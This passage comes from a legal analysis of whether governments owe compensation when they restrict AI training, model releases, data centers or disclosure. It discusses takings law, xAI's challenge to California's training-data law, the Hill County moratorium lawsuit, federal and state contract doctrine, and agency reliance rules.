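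This is an unusually clear case of an earlier commitment making a later policy more expensive. If Congress had promised nothing in 1972, it would have stayed free to change the policy later. Musser recommends that AI regulators likewise avoid promising permanent secrecy when they collect information from developers. Some scholars think that without such a promise, developers would have no valid claim for compensation. Others argue that a government cannot make companies give up a constitutional right as a condition of getting a license.

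The Supreme Court has moved somewhat toward the second view. In the raisin case, the government argued that farmers had accepted its terms by choosing to sell raisins, just as Monsanto had by choosing to sell pesticides. Chief Justice Roberts rejected the comparison: "Raisins are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack." Selling ordinary produce, the Court said, is not a special benefit that the government can trade for property. A regulator defending an AI disclosure law would therefore want judges to see AI as more like a dangerous pesticide than ordinary produce, and a developer challenging the law would want the opposite.

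In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies report the ingredients of each brand and let the state publish them. Musser describes it as the only case in which a court has invalidated an entire statute for taking trade secrets without compensation. The two judges in the majority reached this result for different reasons. One applied the rule on total loss, because publishing a trade secret destroys all its value as a secret. The other thought that this rule covered only land, but found that the law failed the *Penn Central* test.

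A government that loses a takings case normally just has to pay, but Massachusetts lost the whole law. Musser attributes this to the law having no procedure for tobacco companies to claim compensation. The pesticide law required companies to take disputes over the value of their data to arbitration first, and the Supreme Court accepted that arrangement. A state that wants detailed disclosures from AI developers could include a similar procedure, but it might then have to pay them.

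### Five AI restrictions

The government probably wouldn't have to pay for limiting training, because data center owners would keep their buildings, their chips and a legal use for both. On the hypothetical $50 billion site described earlier, a restriction halved the owner's yearly margin. Mugler and Hadacheck lost proportionally much more and received no compensation. Developers would also struggle to show that they didn't expect such a rule, given warnings like the one in Anthropic's listing papers.

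Refusing to approve a new model's release would be even less likely to require compensation, at least if the law already required approval when the developer trained the model. As in *Mitchell Arms*, the developer would have no right to a permission that the government was free to withhold, and it could keep the model, use it internally or apply again. A developer ordered to withdraw a model already on sale would have a stronger claim, because it would already have customers and income from the model. But the artifact traders also lost the right to sell goods they already owned, and they received no compensation. The developer's claim would be weaker if the withdrawal were short, like Anthropic's in June 2026.

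A data center moratorium affects land, so a developer can at least invoke *Lucas*. The claim will usually fail if the land can still be used for farming or warehouses, or if the ban has an end date. A permanent ban that applied to a half-built data center would be much riskier for the government, since the owner might have no other use for the structure and would have spent heavily while construction was legal.

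Disclosure duties vary the most. Reporting test results to a regulator in confidence doesn't destroy a trade secret, and a general public summary may not contain one. Publishing details could do a developer a lot of harm. Musser points out that even limited information about an AI system can help rivals imitate it, or help attackers plant bad data where the developer is likely to collect it. A law that forced a company to publish its training methods in detail would closely resemble the tobacco law in *Philip Morris*.

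An order to delete a model's weights is the most vulnerable of the five to a claim for compensation. The artifact traders kept their feathers and the Tahoe landowners would regain the use of their land, but a developer that deleted every copy would have nothing left of the model. The order would probably single out one company, and it might destroy something that was legal when the company made it. The government would still have decent defenses. It could argue that the weights were a danger to the public, or cite *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), in which the Supreme Court let Virginia order owners to cut down cedar trees that carried an apple tree disease, without paying them for the lost trees. Musser adds that governments can sometimes destroy property in an emergency without paying. These arguments are much weaker if the danger is speculative. A regulator could lower the risk of having to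 pay by requiring the developer to lock the weights away under supervision instead, since the developer would still possess them and might be able to use them later.

When the government orders a company to delete a model as a penalty for breaking the law, the company has little basis for claiming that it expected to keep the model. In 2021, for example, the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete models it had built with users' photos after allegedly deceiving those users.

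### xAI's suit against California

Some of this doctrine now bears on AB 2013, a law California passed in 2024. Since January 1, 2026, it has required developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data, including its sources, whether it contains personal information or copyrighted material, and when they collected it. The law covers systems released since January 2022 and has no exception for trade secrets. Its main purpose is to inform consumers, though some supporters also value it for safety. One supporter, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, argued in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that outsiders need this information to check whether developers have removed data that could help people make weapons.

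xAI sued California's attorney general on December 29, 2025, over the state's law requiring disclosure of generative AI training data. The company said the law took its trade secrets without compensation, forced it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and was too vague to follow. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* quotes xAI's request for an injunction, which said the law "hands competitors a roadmap" to how it trains its models. OpenAI and Anthropic published their summaries and continued operating.

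Before the ruling, Hattingh (2026) explained in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* why the takings claim would be difficult. If xAI had found a clever way to filter its data, it could tell the public that it filters data without revealing how. To win under the rule on total loss, it would have to show that the summary gave away a secret, not just a few clues about one. On the question of expectations, xAI said that it had no reason to foresee the law, which came to its attention a year after it started operating. Hattingh replied that California already makes companies disclose chemicals in cleaning products and cookware, and that nobody starting an AI company in such a new field could assume that regulation would not follow. He thought the law's weak point was its reach back to 2022, since companies cannot now choose to stay out of a market they have already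 served.

Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI's request for an injunction on March 4, 2026. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that he criticized xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes him as finding "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", but a company must show that it is likely to succeed to have a law suspended before trial. He did not decide whether the law is constitutional, and a developer that could point to a specific secret might do better.

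xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit on March 17. In its opening brief in May it called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", as reported by Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California answered on July 15, and its defense of the law as a rule about commercial speech features prominently in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). Outside groups were still filing briefs a week later, among them the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), which supports greater transparency. CAIDP expected a decision before the end of the year.

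Laws aimed at catastrophic risks, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, should be easier to defend. Hattingh notes that both exempt trade secrets and serve a more urgent public interest. He adds that courts more generally protect expectations that are reasonable when a company invests. The current disputes will help decide which expectations are reasonable. If regulators delay disclosure rules until companies have built their business around secrecy, the companies will have a stronger argument against the rules.

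### Hill County and the $100 million claim

On May 12, 2026, the governing board of Hill County, a rural area south of Fort Worth, Texas, voted 3–2 for a one-year moratorium on new data centers outside its towns. Hill County appeared to be the first Texas county to do so, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The moratorium addressed residents' concerns about water, electricity and noise rather than AI safety, but an owner could bring much the same claims against an AI safety restriction.

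The board knew that its legal position was weak. Before the vote, the county attorney, David Holmes, told members that he did not believe they had the authority. Shane Brassell, the county judge (the elected head of the board, despite the title), called the measure "illegal" and then cast the deciding vote for it.

On May 27, the developer RCM Hill filed a federal lawsuit against the county and the three board members who had voted for the moratorium. In its *Plaintiff's Original Complaint* (2026), the company said it had spent over 16 months and nearly $1 million on a planned 1,235-megawatt data center. It had contracts to buy more than 800 acres for over $80 million, or roughly $100,000 an acre, while the county appraised most of the land at $7,100 an acre. The moratorium also threatened the project's place in a statewide process for allocating grid connections, because the company had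 to confirm by July 10 that it needed no further local approval. Missing that deadline could delay the project by a year or more. The company put the county's potential liability at over $100 million.

The board repealed the moratorium unanimously on June 4, eight days after the suit and before any ruling. Jim Holcomb, who had proposed the moratorium, cited "the exposure that the county is subject to", according to Lakelander's *County rescinds data center moratorium* (2026). The board replaced the moratorium with a checklist. Before developers ask the county for road agreements, tax breaks or other discretionary approvals, they must submit detailed plans and pay for outside engineers to review them.

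Holmes had hoped for a quick dismissal, but Lakelander's *Federal suit moves forward despite county reversal* (2026) reported that the company gave no sign of dropping its case after the county's reversal. The company had argued from the start that a repeal would not cancel compensation already due, and the Supreme Court did say in 1987 that a government must pay for the period in which a taking was in force. The two sides had settled by mid-July. According to KXXV's *Data center developer drops lawsuit after U-turn by Hill County*, RCM Hill withdrew the suit and the county agreed to pay $100,000 toward the company's legal fees, 0.1% of the sum in the headlines.

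Hill County probably would not have owed anything close to $100 million. The developer's best argument was that the county lacked the authority to impose its moratorium, which has little to do with takings. Texas counties have only the powers that the state gives them, and the state's attorney general had already advised in 2023 that another county could not impose a moratorium on solar farms. The law firm K&L Gates, which advises developers, suggested in The National Law Review's *Machines Fight Back* (2026) that this was perhaps developers' strongest argument. If a county exceeds its powers, a court will probably strike down the rule, but the county does not automatically owe the developer the value of its project. Robert Paterson, a land-use professor at the University of Texas, however, told The Texas Tribune that the moratorium's end date and the stated need to study health and safety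 risks put the county on "good grounds".

The takings claim had several problems. RCM Hill said the moratorium had made its contracts worth less than nothing because no farmer would pay $100,000 an acre, but the land could still be farmed. Even measured against the contract price, the land lost about 93 percent of its value, almost the same share that Hadacheck lost permanently, and this ban was due to last a year. The company had a letter from Brassell stating that the county had no zoning plan and required no building permit. The letter gave its expectations some support, but it described the current rules and did not promise to keep them.

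The ban also lasted only 23 days. A 10 percent annual return on the entire $80 million land price would be about $500,000 for that period. RCM Hill's much larger figure depended on losing its place in the grid process, but the county repealed the ban five weeks before the July 10 deadline. A court might have disagreed, particularly under the Texas constitution, which also requires payment for property that the state has "damaged". Still, a plausible award would be far smaller than the sum claimed.

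The takings claim worked anyway, and the county repealed its moratorium. A county that saw only a 2 percent chance of losing $100 million would face an expected cost of $2 million, plus legal fees, and it has no large budget to absorb a loss. Naming the three board members personally must have added to the pressure. K&L Gates wrote in *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause on Data Center* (2026) that the repeal appeared to validate the argument that counties lack authority, but it is better evidence that the board was afraid. The board's own lawyer had also told it that the moratorium was unlawful, so nobody can say how much of the decision was due to the takings claim. A similar suit would frighten Congress less, because Congress has clear power to regulate interstate commerce in AI and could easily survive a $100 million award, though the claims against a national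 restriction would be much bigger.

Brassell told Goldenstein (2026), in *Texas county rescinds data center moratorium after lawsuit*, that he considered the moratorium a success. He said some of the less desirable projects had left the county, and the pause had given officials time to write the checklist and find out about other projects. After the settlement, he said the lawsuit "still feels like a loss in many ways", but he also told KXXV that it had revealed several data center plans unknown to the county and had drawn state and national attention. The $100,000 came from a contingency fund, and he said no county services would suffer.

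Hood County, also in rural Texas, had rejected a moratorium earlier in the year. The pressure there came from a state senator, who asked the attorney general on the day of the vote to investigate any county that passed one. Two developers still sued the county, arguing that officials had missed a 30-day deadline in state law for acting on development plans and that their two data center projects, Red and Yellow, therefore had automatic approval. The county replied that the proposals did not meet the legal definition of a development plan. Judge Bryan Bufkin dismissed the suit in July 2026 and barred the companies from bringing it again in the same form, according to KTTZ's *Hood County judge dismisses lawsuit seeking automatic approval of proposed data centers* (2026). As reported, the case concerned the deadline and not takings, so it provides little evidence about compensation.

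A federal judge in Tennessee dismissed a challenge to another data center moratorium, partly because the developer had been inconsistent about what property interest it was claiming, as Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit* reported. The developer may try again. In North Carolina, a land company has sued Chatham County over a 12-month moratorium that blocks a 750-megawatt project. North State Journal's *Chatham County faces lawsuit over data center moratorium* (2026) reports that the company says it had invested $11 million and acquired "vested rights", which legally protect a project begun under the old rules. That investment is more than ten times what RCM Hill had spent, and the land was already zoned for heavy industry.

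## Can a contract or subsidy agreement block a later restriction?

A contract with the federal government almost never stops Congress from passing a safety restriction, but it can require the government to compensate a company that loses money because of the restriction. To win a contract claim, the company only has to show that the government made a promise, broke it and caused a loss, not that a rule burdened its property too heavily, as it would in a takings case. Courts normally try to put the company in the position it would have been in if the government had kept its promise, so damages can include lost profit. The amount depends on what the government promised, which is very little in most AI purchases.

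### Ending an ordinary purchase

Nearly every federal purchase contract allows termination for convenience, which lets the agency end the contract without claiming that the vendor did anything wrong. The agency pays for the work done, including a reasonable profit on it, and for the cost of winding down, such as fees for canceling subcontracts. It does not pay the profit the vendor expected from the rest of the contract. Similarly, under the standard terms for commercial products, which cover many software subscriptions, the vendor gets a share of the price that matches the share of the work it has done, plus reasonable charges that it can show resulted from the termination.

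Vendors cannot easily bargain away the government's right to cancel a contract. In *G. L. Christian & Associates v. United States* (1963), the Army had canceled a housing project at Fort Polk, Louisiana, although the contract lacked the usual clause allowing it to do so. The Court of Claims read the clause into the contract because federal regulations required it, so the builder could not recover the profits it had expected. An agency may not cancel in bad faith, but vendors rarely prove that it did.

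Many five-year federal contracts also commit the agency to only one year, with an option to renew for each of the next four. If the agency declines an option, it owes nothing for that year. Some AI deals follow different rules, however. The Pentagon signed its 2025 prototype deals with four AI developers as "other transactions", a type of agreement that is exempt from most purchasing regulations. In those deals, the vendor's rights on termination depend on the terms the two sides agreed to in writing.

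### When a new law gets in the way

If an agency wants to continue an agreement but a new law prevents it, the government can invoke the sovereign acts doctrine. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), Horowitz had bought surplus silk from the Army, which agreed to ship it promptly to New York. Another federal agency, the Railroad Administration, then stopped freight shipments of silk. By the time the silk arrived in March 1920, the price had fallen and Horowitz's customer refused to take it. The Court rejected his claim for the $10,811.84 he lost, holding that the United States, as a contractor, is not liable for its "public and general acts as a sovereign".

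A private seller held up by the same embargo could also have pleaded that the law made delivery impossible. The Court gave the government the same excuse, so its reasoning is less one-sided than it sounds. A ban on running a dangerous AI model anywhere in the country would resemble the silk embargo. The government would have a weaker defense if the ban covered only its own agencies, or if Congress named a single vendor.

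Courts also presume that a government has not promised to keep the law unchanged. They find that it gave up a power such as taxation only if the contract says so in unmistakable terms. In *Merrion v. Jicarilla Apache Tribe* (1982), oil companies had leased tribal land in return for fixed royalties, and the tribe later taxed what they extracted. The leases did not mention taxes, and the Supreme Court refused to treat that silence as a promise not to tax. By the same reasoning, a vendor whose contract provides for five years of AI services cannot claim that Congress agreed not to restrict its models during that time.

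### Winstar and the promise to cover a loss

A company can overcome that presumption if the government promised to bear the cost of a change in the law. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), which arose from the collapse of American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, in the 1980s. By 1985 the federal fund that insured their deposits had $4.55 billion, but regulators estimated that closing all the insolvent thrifts would cost $15.8 billion. Regulators instead persuaded healthy thrifts and outside investors to take over failing thrifts, arranging more than 300 of these mergers between 1980 and 1986.

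The regulators had little cash to offer, so they offered favorable accounting. Suppose a failing thrift owed its depositors $1 billion and had assets worth $900 million. The regulators let a buyer record the $100 million shortfall as an asset, called supervisory goodwill, and count it toward the capital that every thrift had to hold. Congress ended this practice in 1989. Three thrifts sued. Regulators had already seized two of them for holding too little capital, and the third had survived by raising private money.

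The thrifts won 7–2. Justice Souter, writing for four justices, treated the agreements as a kind of insurance. The regulators could not stop Congress from changing the law, but they could promise to cover the loss if it did. He borrowed Oliver Wendell Holmes's example of someone who makes a binding promise that it will rain tomorrow and so takes on the risk of a dry day. Because the thrifts wanted money rather than an exemption from the new law, Souter saw no need for an unmistakable promise. Justice Scalia and two others thought an unmistakable promise was required, but that the government had made one.

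The government also argued that the 1989 law was a public and general act, like the silk embargo. Souter and two colleagues replied that a law does not qualify if it has the substantial effect of releasing the government from its own contracts. No other justice joined that part of the opinion, so its authority is limited. Four justices agreed on the narrower point that a change in the law cannot excuse the government from an agreement made specifically to decide who would bear the risk of such a change.

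Souter admitted that promises like these "may indirectly deter needed governmental regulation by raising its costs". He accepted that risk for two reasons. Congress had authorized the regulators to guarantee buyers against loss, and companies would charge the government more if it could escape its contracts by passing a statute. An AI company with a similar promise could make the same argument, and it is a good one. In the thrift cases, the public got something in return for the promise, because the buyers took over debts that the insurance fund would otherwise have had to pay.

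After the ruling on liability, courts still had to decide the damages. Glendale Federal, the thrift that had survived, won about $909 million at trial in 1999. An appeals court threw out the calculation, and the final award was about $381 million.

### What broken promises have cost

In 1981 Mobil and Marathon paid the government a total of $156 million for renewable ten-year leases to explore for oil off North Carolina. In 1990 Congress passed the Outer Banks Protection Act, which made the Interior Department delay approvals while it gathered more environmental information. The leases required the companies to follow some future regulations, but not a new statute of this kind. In *Mobil Oil v. United States* (2000), the Supreme Court ordered the government to return the money. Oil & Gas Journal's *High court upholds damages due oil firms for voided leases* (2000) reported that the vote was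 8–1.

The justices held that the government could have good reasons for changing its policy through the environmental law and still owe the companies a refund. The companies didn't have to show that they would have found oil, or even that they would have received permission to drill. When the case went back to the lower court, the government argued that it should repay less because falling oil prices had made the leases less valuable. The Federal Circuit rejected that argument in *Marathon Oil Co. v. United States* (2000), awarding Mobil $78,257,565 and Marathon $78,242,368.59.

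The companies still lost money. They could not recover their annual rent, and the awards included no interest for the two decades the government had held their money, during which consumer prices nearly doubled.

A much larger bill comes from nuclear waste. Under a 1982 law, power companies paid fees to the Department of Energy, which promised to start collecting their spent fuel by January 31, 1998. The department still has nowhere to put the fuel, so the companies have had to store it themselves, and they sue to recover the cost. By September 30, 2025, the government had paid them $12.2 billion, including $8.9 billion in settlements and $3.3 billion in court judgments, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The $12.2 Billion Nuclear Waste Bill* (2026). The department expects to pay another $38.6 billion to $44.3 billion.

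The government keeps paying because a settlement covers only part of the delay. It paid $1.1 billion in fiscal year 2025 alone. Bureaucracy Times' *DOE's Nuclear Waste Breach* (2026) describes a $145 million judgment that an appeals court upheld in a fifth round of damages over the same failure. No safety restriction caused the breach, so the case is a poor guide to what an AI law would cost. But it shows how expensive an open-ended promise can become when the government can neither keep it nor get out of it. It also shows that damages may do little to change policy, since the government has paid for more than two decades without opening a site.

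One reason may be that the Treasury's Judgment Fund pays the damages, not the Department of Energy, according to the American Nuclear Society's *U.S. spent fuel liability jumps to $44.5 billion*. Congress does not have to vote on each payment, and the department does not lose staff or programs. In a dispute over an ordinary purchase, however, the agency must repay the fund from its own budget, so an official deciding whether to stop using an AI product has more reason to worry about a lawsuit.

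The closest precedent for an AI safety restriction may be a court case over satellite launches. In 1985 the communications company Hughes signed an agreement with NASA to launch ten satellites on the space shuttle. After *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew, President Reagan ended most commercial shuttle launches, and Hughes had to use more expensive rockets. An appeals court read the contract as the government's promise to bear the cost if the launch policy changed, and Hughes eventually recovered about $103 million. Nobody could make NASA launch the satellites, and the new policy stayed in force.

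None of these agreements was an ordinary purchase that the government could end cheaply for its own convenience. In AI, the most similar contracts are leases of federal land, promises to buy a data center's output, and loan guarantees. A loan guarantee can cost the government money even if the government breaks no promise, because it has to pay the lender if a restriction cuts a data center's income and the owner defaults.

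### A five-year contract for a banned model

Suppose an agency agrees to pay an AI vendor $20 million a year for five years. The vendor spends $6 million at the start on a secure installation, which it plans to recover at $1.2 million a year. Running the service costs another $14 million a year, leaving an annual profit of $4.8 million. After two years, Congress bans the model's use. The agency has paid $40 million by then, but the vendor still has $3.6 million of the installation cost to recover and must also pay $1 million to end a server lease.

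If the agency terminates for convenience, the vendor can claim up to $4.6 million, made up of the $3.6 million and the $1 million. It may get less, because it has to document these costs and the agency may dispute whether the termination caused them. It gets none of the $14.4 million in profit it expected over the remaining three years.

A general law could leave the vendor with even less. If Congress bans the model for everyone, the agency can argue that the law excuses it from the rest of the contract, as the embargo excused the Army. The vendor keeps the $40 million for work done but might recover nothing more. The agency may well send a termination notice anyway, because that procedure is familiar and cheaper than a lawsuit. If the ban covered only federal agencies, the vendor could cite *Winstar* and claim that the government had broken its own contract. But courts often treat such a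 breach as if the agency had terminated for convenience, which brings the vendor back to about $4.6 million.

The result changes if the government promised to compensate the vendor for any loss from a change in the law. The vendor has lost $60 million in fees and avoided $42 million in running costs, for a net loss of $18 million. The $1 million lease payment brings the total to $19 million. A court would subtract whatever the vendor could earn by using the same servers for other customers. If chips are scarce, those earnings might cover most of the loss.

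| Situation | What the vendor can recover beyond the $40 million already paid |
|---|---|
| Agency declines to renew a yearly option | Usually nothing |
| General ban excuses the agency | Possibly nothing |
| Agency terminates for convenience | Up to $4.6 million |
| Government promised to cover losses from legal change | Up to $19 million, less earnings from reusing the servers |

Even the largest sum is less than one year's fees, and the ban stays in force in every case. A vendor would struggle to get the promise in the last row because the agency's right to terminate for convenience would weaken it. A careful vendor would want the contract to state that the higher payment applies even if the agency terminates, but a court might still refuse to enforce that term if it conflicts with the purchasing regulations.

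### Promises by states and cities

The Contract Clause of the US Constitution also limits state and local governments, but not Congress. It forbids states to pass laws "impairing the Obligation of Contracts", including contracts between private parties. A company that wins under this clause can stop the state from enforcing the law against its contract, so a contract can block a state restriction, although this seldom happens.

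The modern test comes from *Sveen v. Melin* (2018). Mark Sveen named his wife, Kaye Melin, as his life insurance beneficiary. Minnesota later passed a law that automatically canceled such a choice on divorce. The couple divorced, Sveen died without changing the policy, and Melin claimed the money. Under the test, a court first decides whether the law substantially impairs a contract. It considers how far the law undermines the bargain, whether the law upsets reasonable expectations, and whether the affected party could have protected their rights. If the impairment is substantial, the law survives only if it is an appropriate and reasonable way to pursue a significant and legitimate public purpose.

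Melin lost 8–1 at the first stage. The Supreme Court thought that most divorced people would want the change, that divorce courts could already have ordered it, and that Sveen could have restored Melin as beneficiary by sending in a form. If a ban suddenly made an AI developer's customer contracts worthless, the developer would have a better case on impairment, because it could not reverse the ban's effect so easily. It would then have to persuade a court that preventing serious harm was not a good enough reason for the law, or that the law was an unreasonable way to do it.

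Courts examine a state's actions more closely when it breaks its own promises, because it may be trying to save itself money. In 1962, New York and New Jersey promised their Port Authority's bondholders that the agency would limit its spending on loss-making passenger rail. In 1974, the states repealed the promise to put more money into public transport. In *United States Trust Co. v. New Jersey* (1977), the Supreme Court struck down the repeal 4–3, partly because the states had other ways to support rail travel.

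But a state cannot bargain away its power to protect public health, safety and morals. Mississippi granted a company a charter to run lotteries and then banned lotteries, and the company lost in *Stone v. Mississippi* (1880) for this reason. Under these cases together, a state that has made a clear long-term promise to a data center may find it easier to limit what the owner does there for safety reasons than to start taxing its servers.

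In *State Regulation Of Data Centers* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects Contract Clause challenges mainly where states apply new laws to existing data centers. It thinks companies would probably need extraordinary facts to win, such as an outright ban on sites already operating. WilmerHale advises companies in the industry, so it has no obvious reason to understate their chances.

### Virginia's tax agreements

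Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, is an example of how a tax break can become a long commitment. Operators that invest at least $150 million and create 50 jobs can buy servers and other equipment without paying sales tax. This saved them $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year, according to the state legislature's audit commission. To qualify, each operator must sign a memorandum of understanding with the state's economic development agency. In 2016, the legislature set the exemption to run until 2035. A 2023 law extends it to 2040 for operators that invest $35 billion and create 1,000 jobs, and to 2050 for those that reach $100 billion and 2,500 jobs.

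If the exemption were repealed early, operators would pay tax only on equipment they bought afterward, but AI data centers need new chips every few years. Replacing the $35 billion of chips at the hypothetical site described earlier would cost an extra $2.1 billion at northern Virginia's 6 percent sales tax rate. An operator could also lose the later years of the exemption that it had been working toward.

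An operator's chance of winning a lawsuit depends on the wording of its memorandum. State law requires the memorandum to explain how to count jobs and investment, set a timetable, and provide for repayment if the operator falls short, but those terms mostly bind the company. The 2035 date in the statute probably isn't enough by itself to support a claim, because legislatures can normally repeal their own laws. In *Winstar*, Souter gave a tax rebate claim as his example of a case in which the promise must be unmistakable, since a refund would cancel the tax. An operator that had already invested $35 billion in return for five more years of the exemption would have a much stronger argument than one that had only hoped the exemption would last.

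Legislators have started to reconsider these tax breaks. In February 2026, budget writers in Virginia's Senate proposed ending the exemption at the start of 2027. Ohio also writes its exemption into agreements with individual companies, and in June 2025 its governor vetoed a repeal that the legislature had passed. Minnesota ended its sales tax exemption for electricity used in large data centers that year, but the same law lengthened the exemption for computer equipment to 35 years.

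Federal tax breaks are easier to withdraw. The AI Now Institute wants Congress to repeal the rule that lets companies deduct the full cost of data center equipment at once. The deduction is part of the general tax code, and companies don't sign an agreement with the government to get it, so repeal would not break a contract.

A state safety restriction would not normally breach a tax agreement either. If Virginia limited the training of AI models, an operator could still buy its servers tax-free. The operator might even owe the state money if the limit made it cancel an expansion and fall short of the jobs or investment it had promised. It would then argue that the state had caused the shortfall and should not collect, and the outcome would again depend on the agreement's terms on changes in the law.

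## What must regulators do about people who relied on the old rules?

A developer that has no contract with the government and no takings claim can still challenge a federal agency's new AI rule in court. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, judges must set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". The Supreme Court has read this to mean that an agency may change its policy, but must acknowledge the change, give good reasons for it, and consider people who relied heavily on the old policy. If the agency fails to do this, a court can set the rule aside until the agency produces a better explanation, but the agency does not have to compensate anyone.

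### Four changes of policy

In the Supreme Court case *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), Justice Scalia wrote that an agency changing its policy must explain itself more fully if people have come to rely seriously on the old policy, or if the agency contradicts its own earlier findings of fact. It does not have to persuade judges that its new reasons are better than its old ones. For years the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had not treated a single passing expletive on television as indecent. It dropped that exception in 2004, then applied the new policy to two award shows that Fox had aired live in 2002 and 2003. The Court upheld the change 5–4. The FCC had openly acknowledged that it was departing from its earlier decisions, and it predicted that broadcasters would air more expletives if it kept the exception.

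The FCC's decision not to fine Fox helped its case. But when the dispute returned to the Court in 2012, the justices threw out the findings against Fox because the company could not have known about the new policy when it aired the shows. Agencies face less legal risk when they tighten rules for the future than when they penalize people for what they did under the old ones.

The Labor Department did worse in *Encino Motorcars, LLC v. Navarro* (2016). Federal law entitles most employees to overtime pay after 40 hours a week, but it exempts salesmen and mechanics at car dealerships. In 1970 the department decided that the exemption did not cover service advisors, who sell repair work to customers. It reversed that position in 1978, and dealers set their advisors' pay accordingly for the next three decades. In 2008 the department proposed to write the exemption for advisors into its regulations,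 but in 2011 it issued a rule denying them the exemption, with almost no explanation. Dealers now had to redesign their pay systems and could face large claims for back pay. The Supreme Court refused to give the 2011 rule any weight, because the department had not explained why it was overturning a policy the industry relied on. The Court left open whether the exemption covered service advisors, and two years later it decided 5–4 that it did.

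*Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) concerned people's lives more than their investments. In 2012 the department created DACA, which let some unauthorized immigrants who had arrived as children apply for two years' protection from deportation and permission to work. About 700,000 people took part. In 2017 the department announced that it would end the program because the attorney general considered it unlawful.

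Both sides agreed that the Department of Homeland Security could end DACA, but the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against the department because of how it had made the decision. The department had not considered keeping the protection from deportation while ending the work permits, and it had ignored the degrees, careers and businesses that participants had started. The government replied that nobody could reasonably rely on a program whose benefits lasted two years at a time and which expressly created no rights. Chief Justice Roberts accepted that this might be a good argument, but said the department should have considered it before deciding. It could then have given people time to finish a degree or medical treatment, or concluded that their reliance deserved little weight. The Court also refused to consider new reasons that another secretary had offered nine months later.

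### The e-cigarette makers

AI developers can learn most from *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025), because it concerned products that companies were already selling when the government began to require approval. In 2016 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided that a 2009 tobacco law covered e-cigarettes, which made most of them illegal to sell without its permission. It delayed enforcement for two to three years so that manufacturers could apply, and it issued several rounds of guidance on what to submit. More than 500 companies applied to sell over 6.5 million products. In 2021 the FDA rejected more than a million flavored ones.

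Two makers of flavored e-cigarette liquids argued that the FDA had misled them. They had submitted a review of published research, partly because an FDA presentation had said the agency required "no specific studies". The FDA then rejected their applications for lacking strong evidence, such as a randomized trial, that their flavors helped smokers more than tobacco-flavored products did. An appeals court called this a surprise switch.

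The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Judges must first ask whether the agency changed its policy, and the Court found that the FDA had not changed its policy on evidence. The FDA had never promised that any particular kind of study would be enough, and it had warned that literature reviews were a weaker form of support. The makers had also hoped for gentler treatment because the FDA's guidance prioritized enforcement against a different type of device. Justice Alito wrote that a belief about how an agency will use its discretion is not a serious reliance interest. Unlike the car dealers, who had relied on a settled policy for decades, these companies were in the first large group of applicants under a new system.

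The FDA did make one mistake that it didn't defend. It had described the companies' marketing plans, which explained how they would keep their products away from minors, as "critical" to its review, but then decided not to evaluate them "for the sake of efficiency". The Supreme Court sent the case back for the appeals court to reconsider whether this error affected the outcome.

The ruling leaves AI regulators considerable freedom to change their guidance. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the duty to explain a change applies to nonbinding guidance. A developer that followed voluntary testing advice for a year or two would therefore have a weak complaint if the advice became stricter. This is hard on companies, since they cannot make an agency commit itself and may spend heavily on the wrong tests. Alito conceded that applicants may have expected a lower standard than the one the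 FDA applied. An agency that wants to stay free to change its position has a legal incentive to give vague advice, but companies need specific advice to comply.

### What a defeat costs the agency

People can use the Administrative Procedure Act to seek relief "other than money damages". If they win, the court usually tells the agency to reconsider and may cancel the rule in the meantime. The agency can then adopt the same policy again with a proper explanation.

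A delay may still decide the outcome. The administration that tried to end DACA in 2017 left office in January 2021 without having done so. A court case of similar length over an AI rule would outlast several generations of models. Even without a lawsuit, proposing a rule, collecting comments and answering them can be slow. The FDA proposed its rule on e-cigarette applications in 2019 and finished it in October 2021, after the agency had begun rejecting products case by case. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) consider this mismatch between the speeds of rulemaking and AI progress one of the largest obstacles to an approval system for AI models.

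Congress does not have to explain itself in this way, because the Administrative Procedure Act covers only agencies. If Congress required approval before the release of powerful models, developers could not challenge the law for ignoring their reliance. They would need a constitutional claim or a contract like the ones the oil companies had. Mark and Scher think a federal approval system would need a new statute anyway, since courts expect Congress to clearly authorize rules this important. But Congress would probably leave the details to an agency, which would have to give reasons whenever it changed them.

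The statute could also reduce disputes over what developers were entitled to expect. In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, Mark (2025) advises the government to define when a developer gains a legal interest in its model, because the Constitution requires a fair procedure before the government takes that interest away. If the interest begins only on approval, a developer awaiting a decision has no right to sell its model, like the rifle importer in *Mitchell Arms*.

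### Legitimate expectations in the EU

European Union law looks more generous to people who relied on the old rules. Its principle of protecting "legitimate expectations" binds the EU's legislature as well as its officials, and a breach can lead to damages. In practice, companies rarely win. EU courts require precise, unconditional and consistent assurances from an authorized source, and a general impression that the rules would stay the same is not enough.

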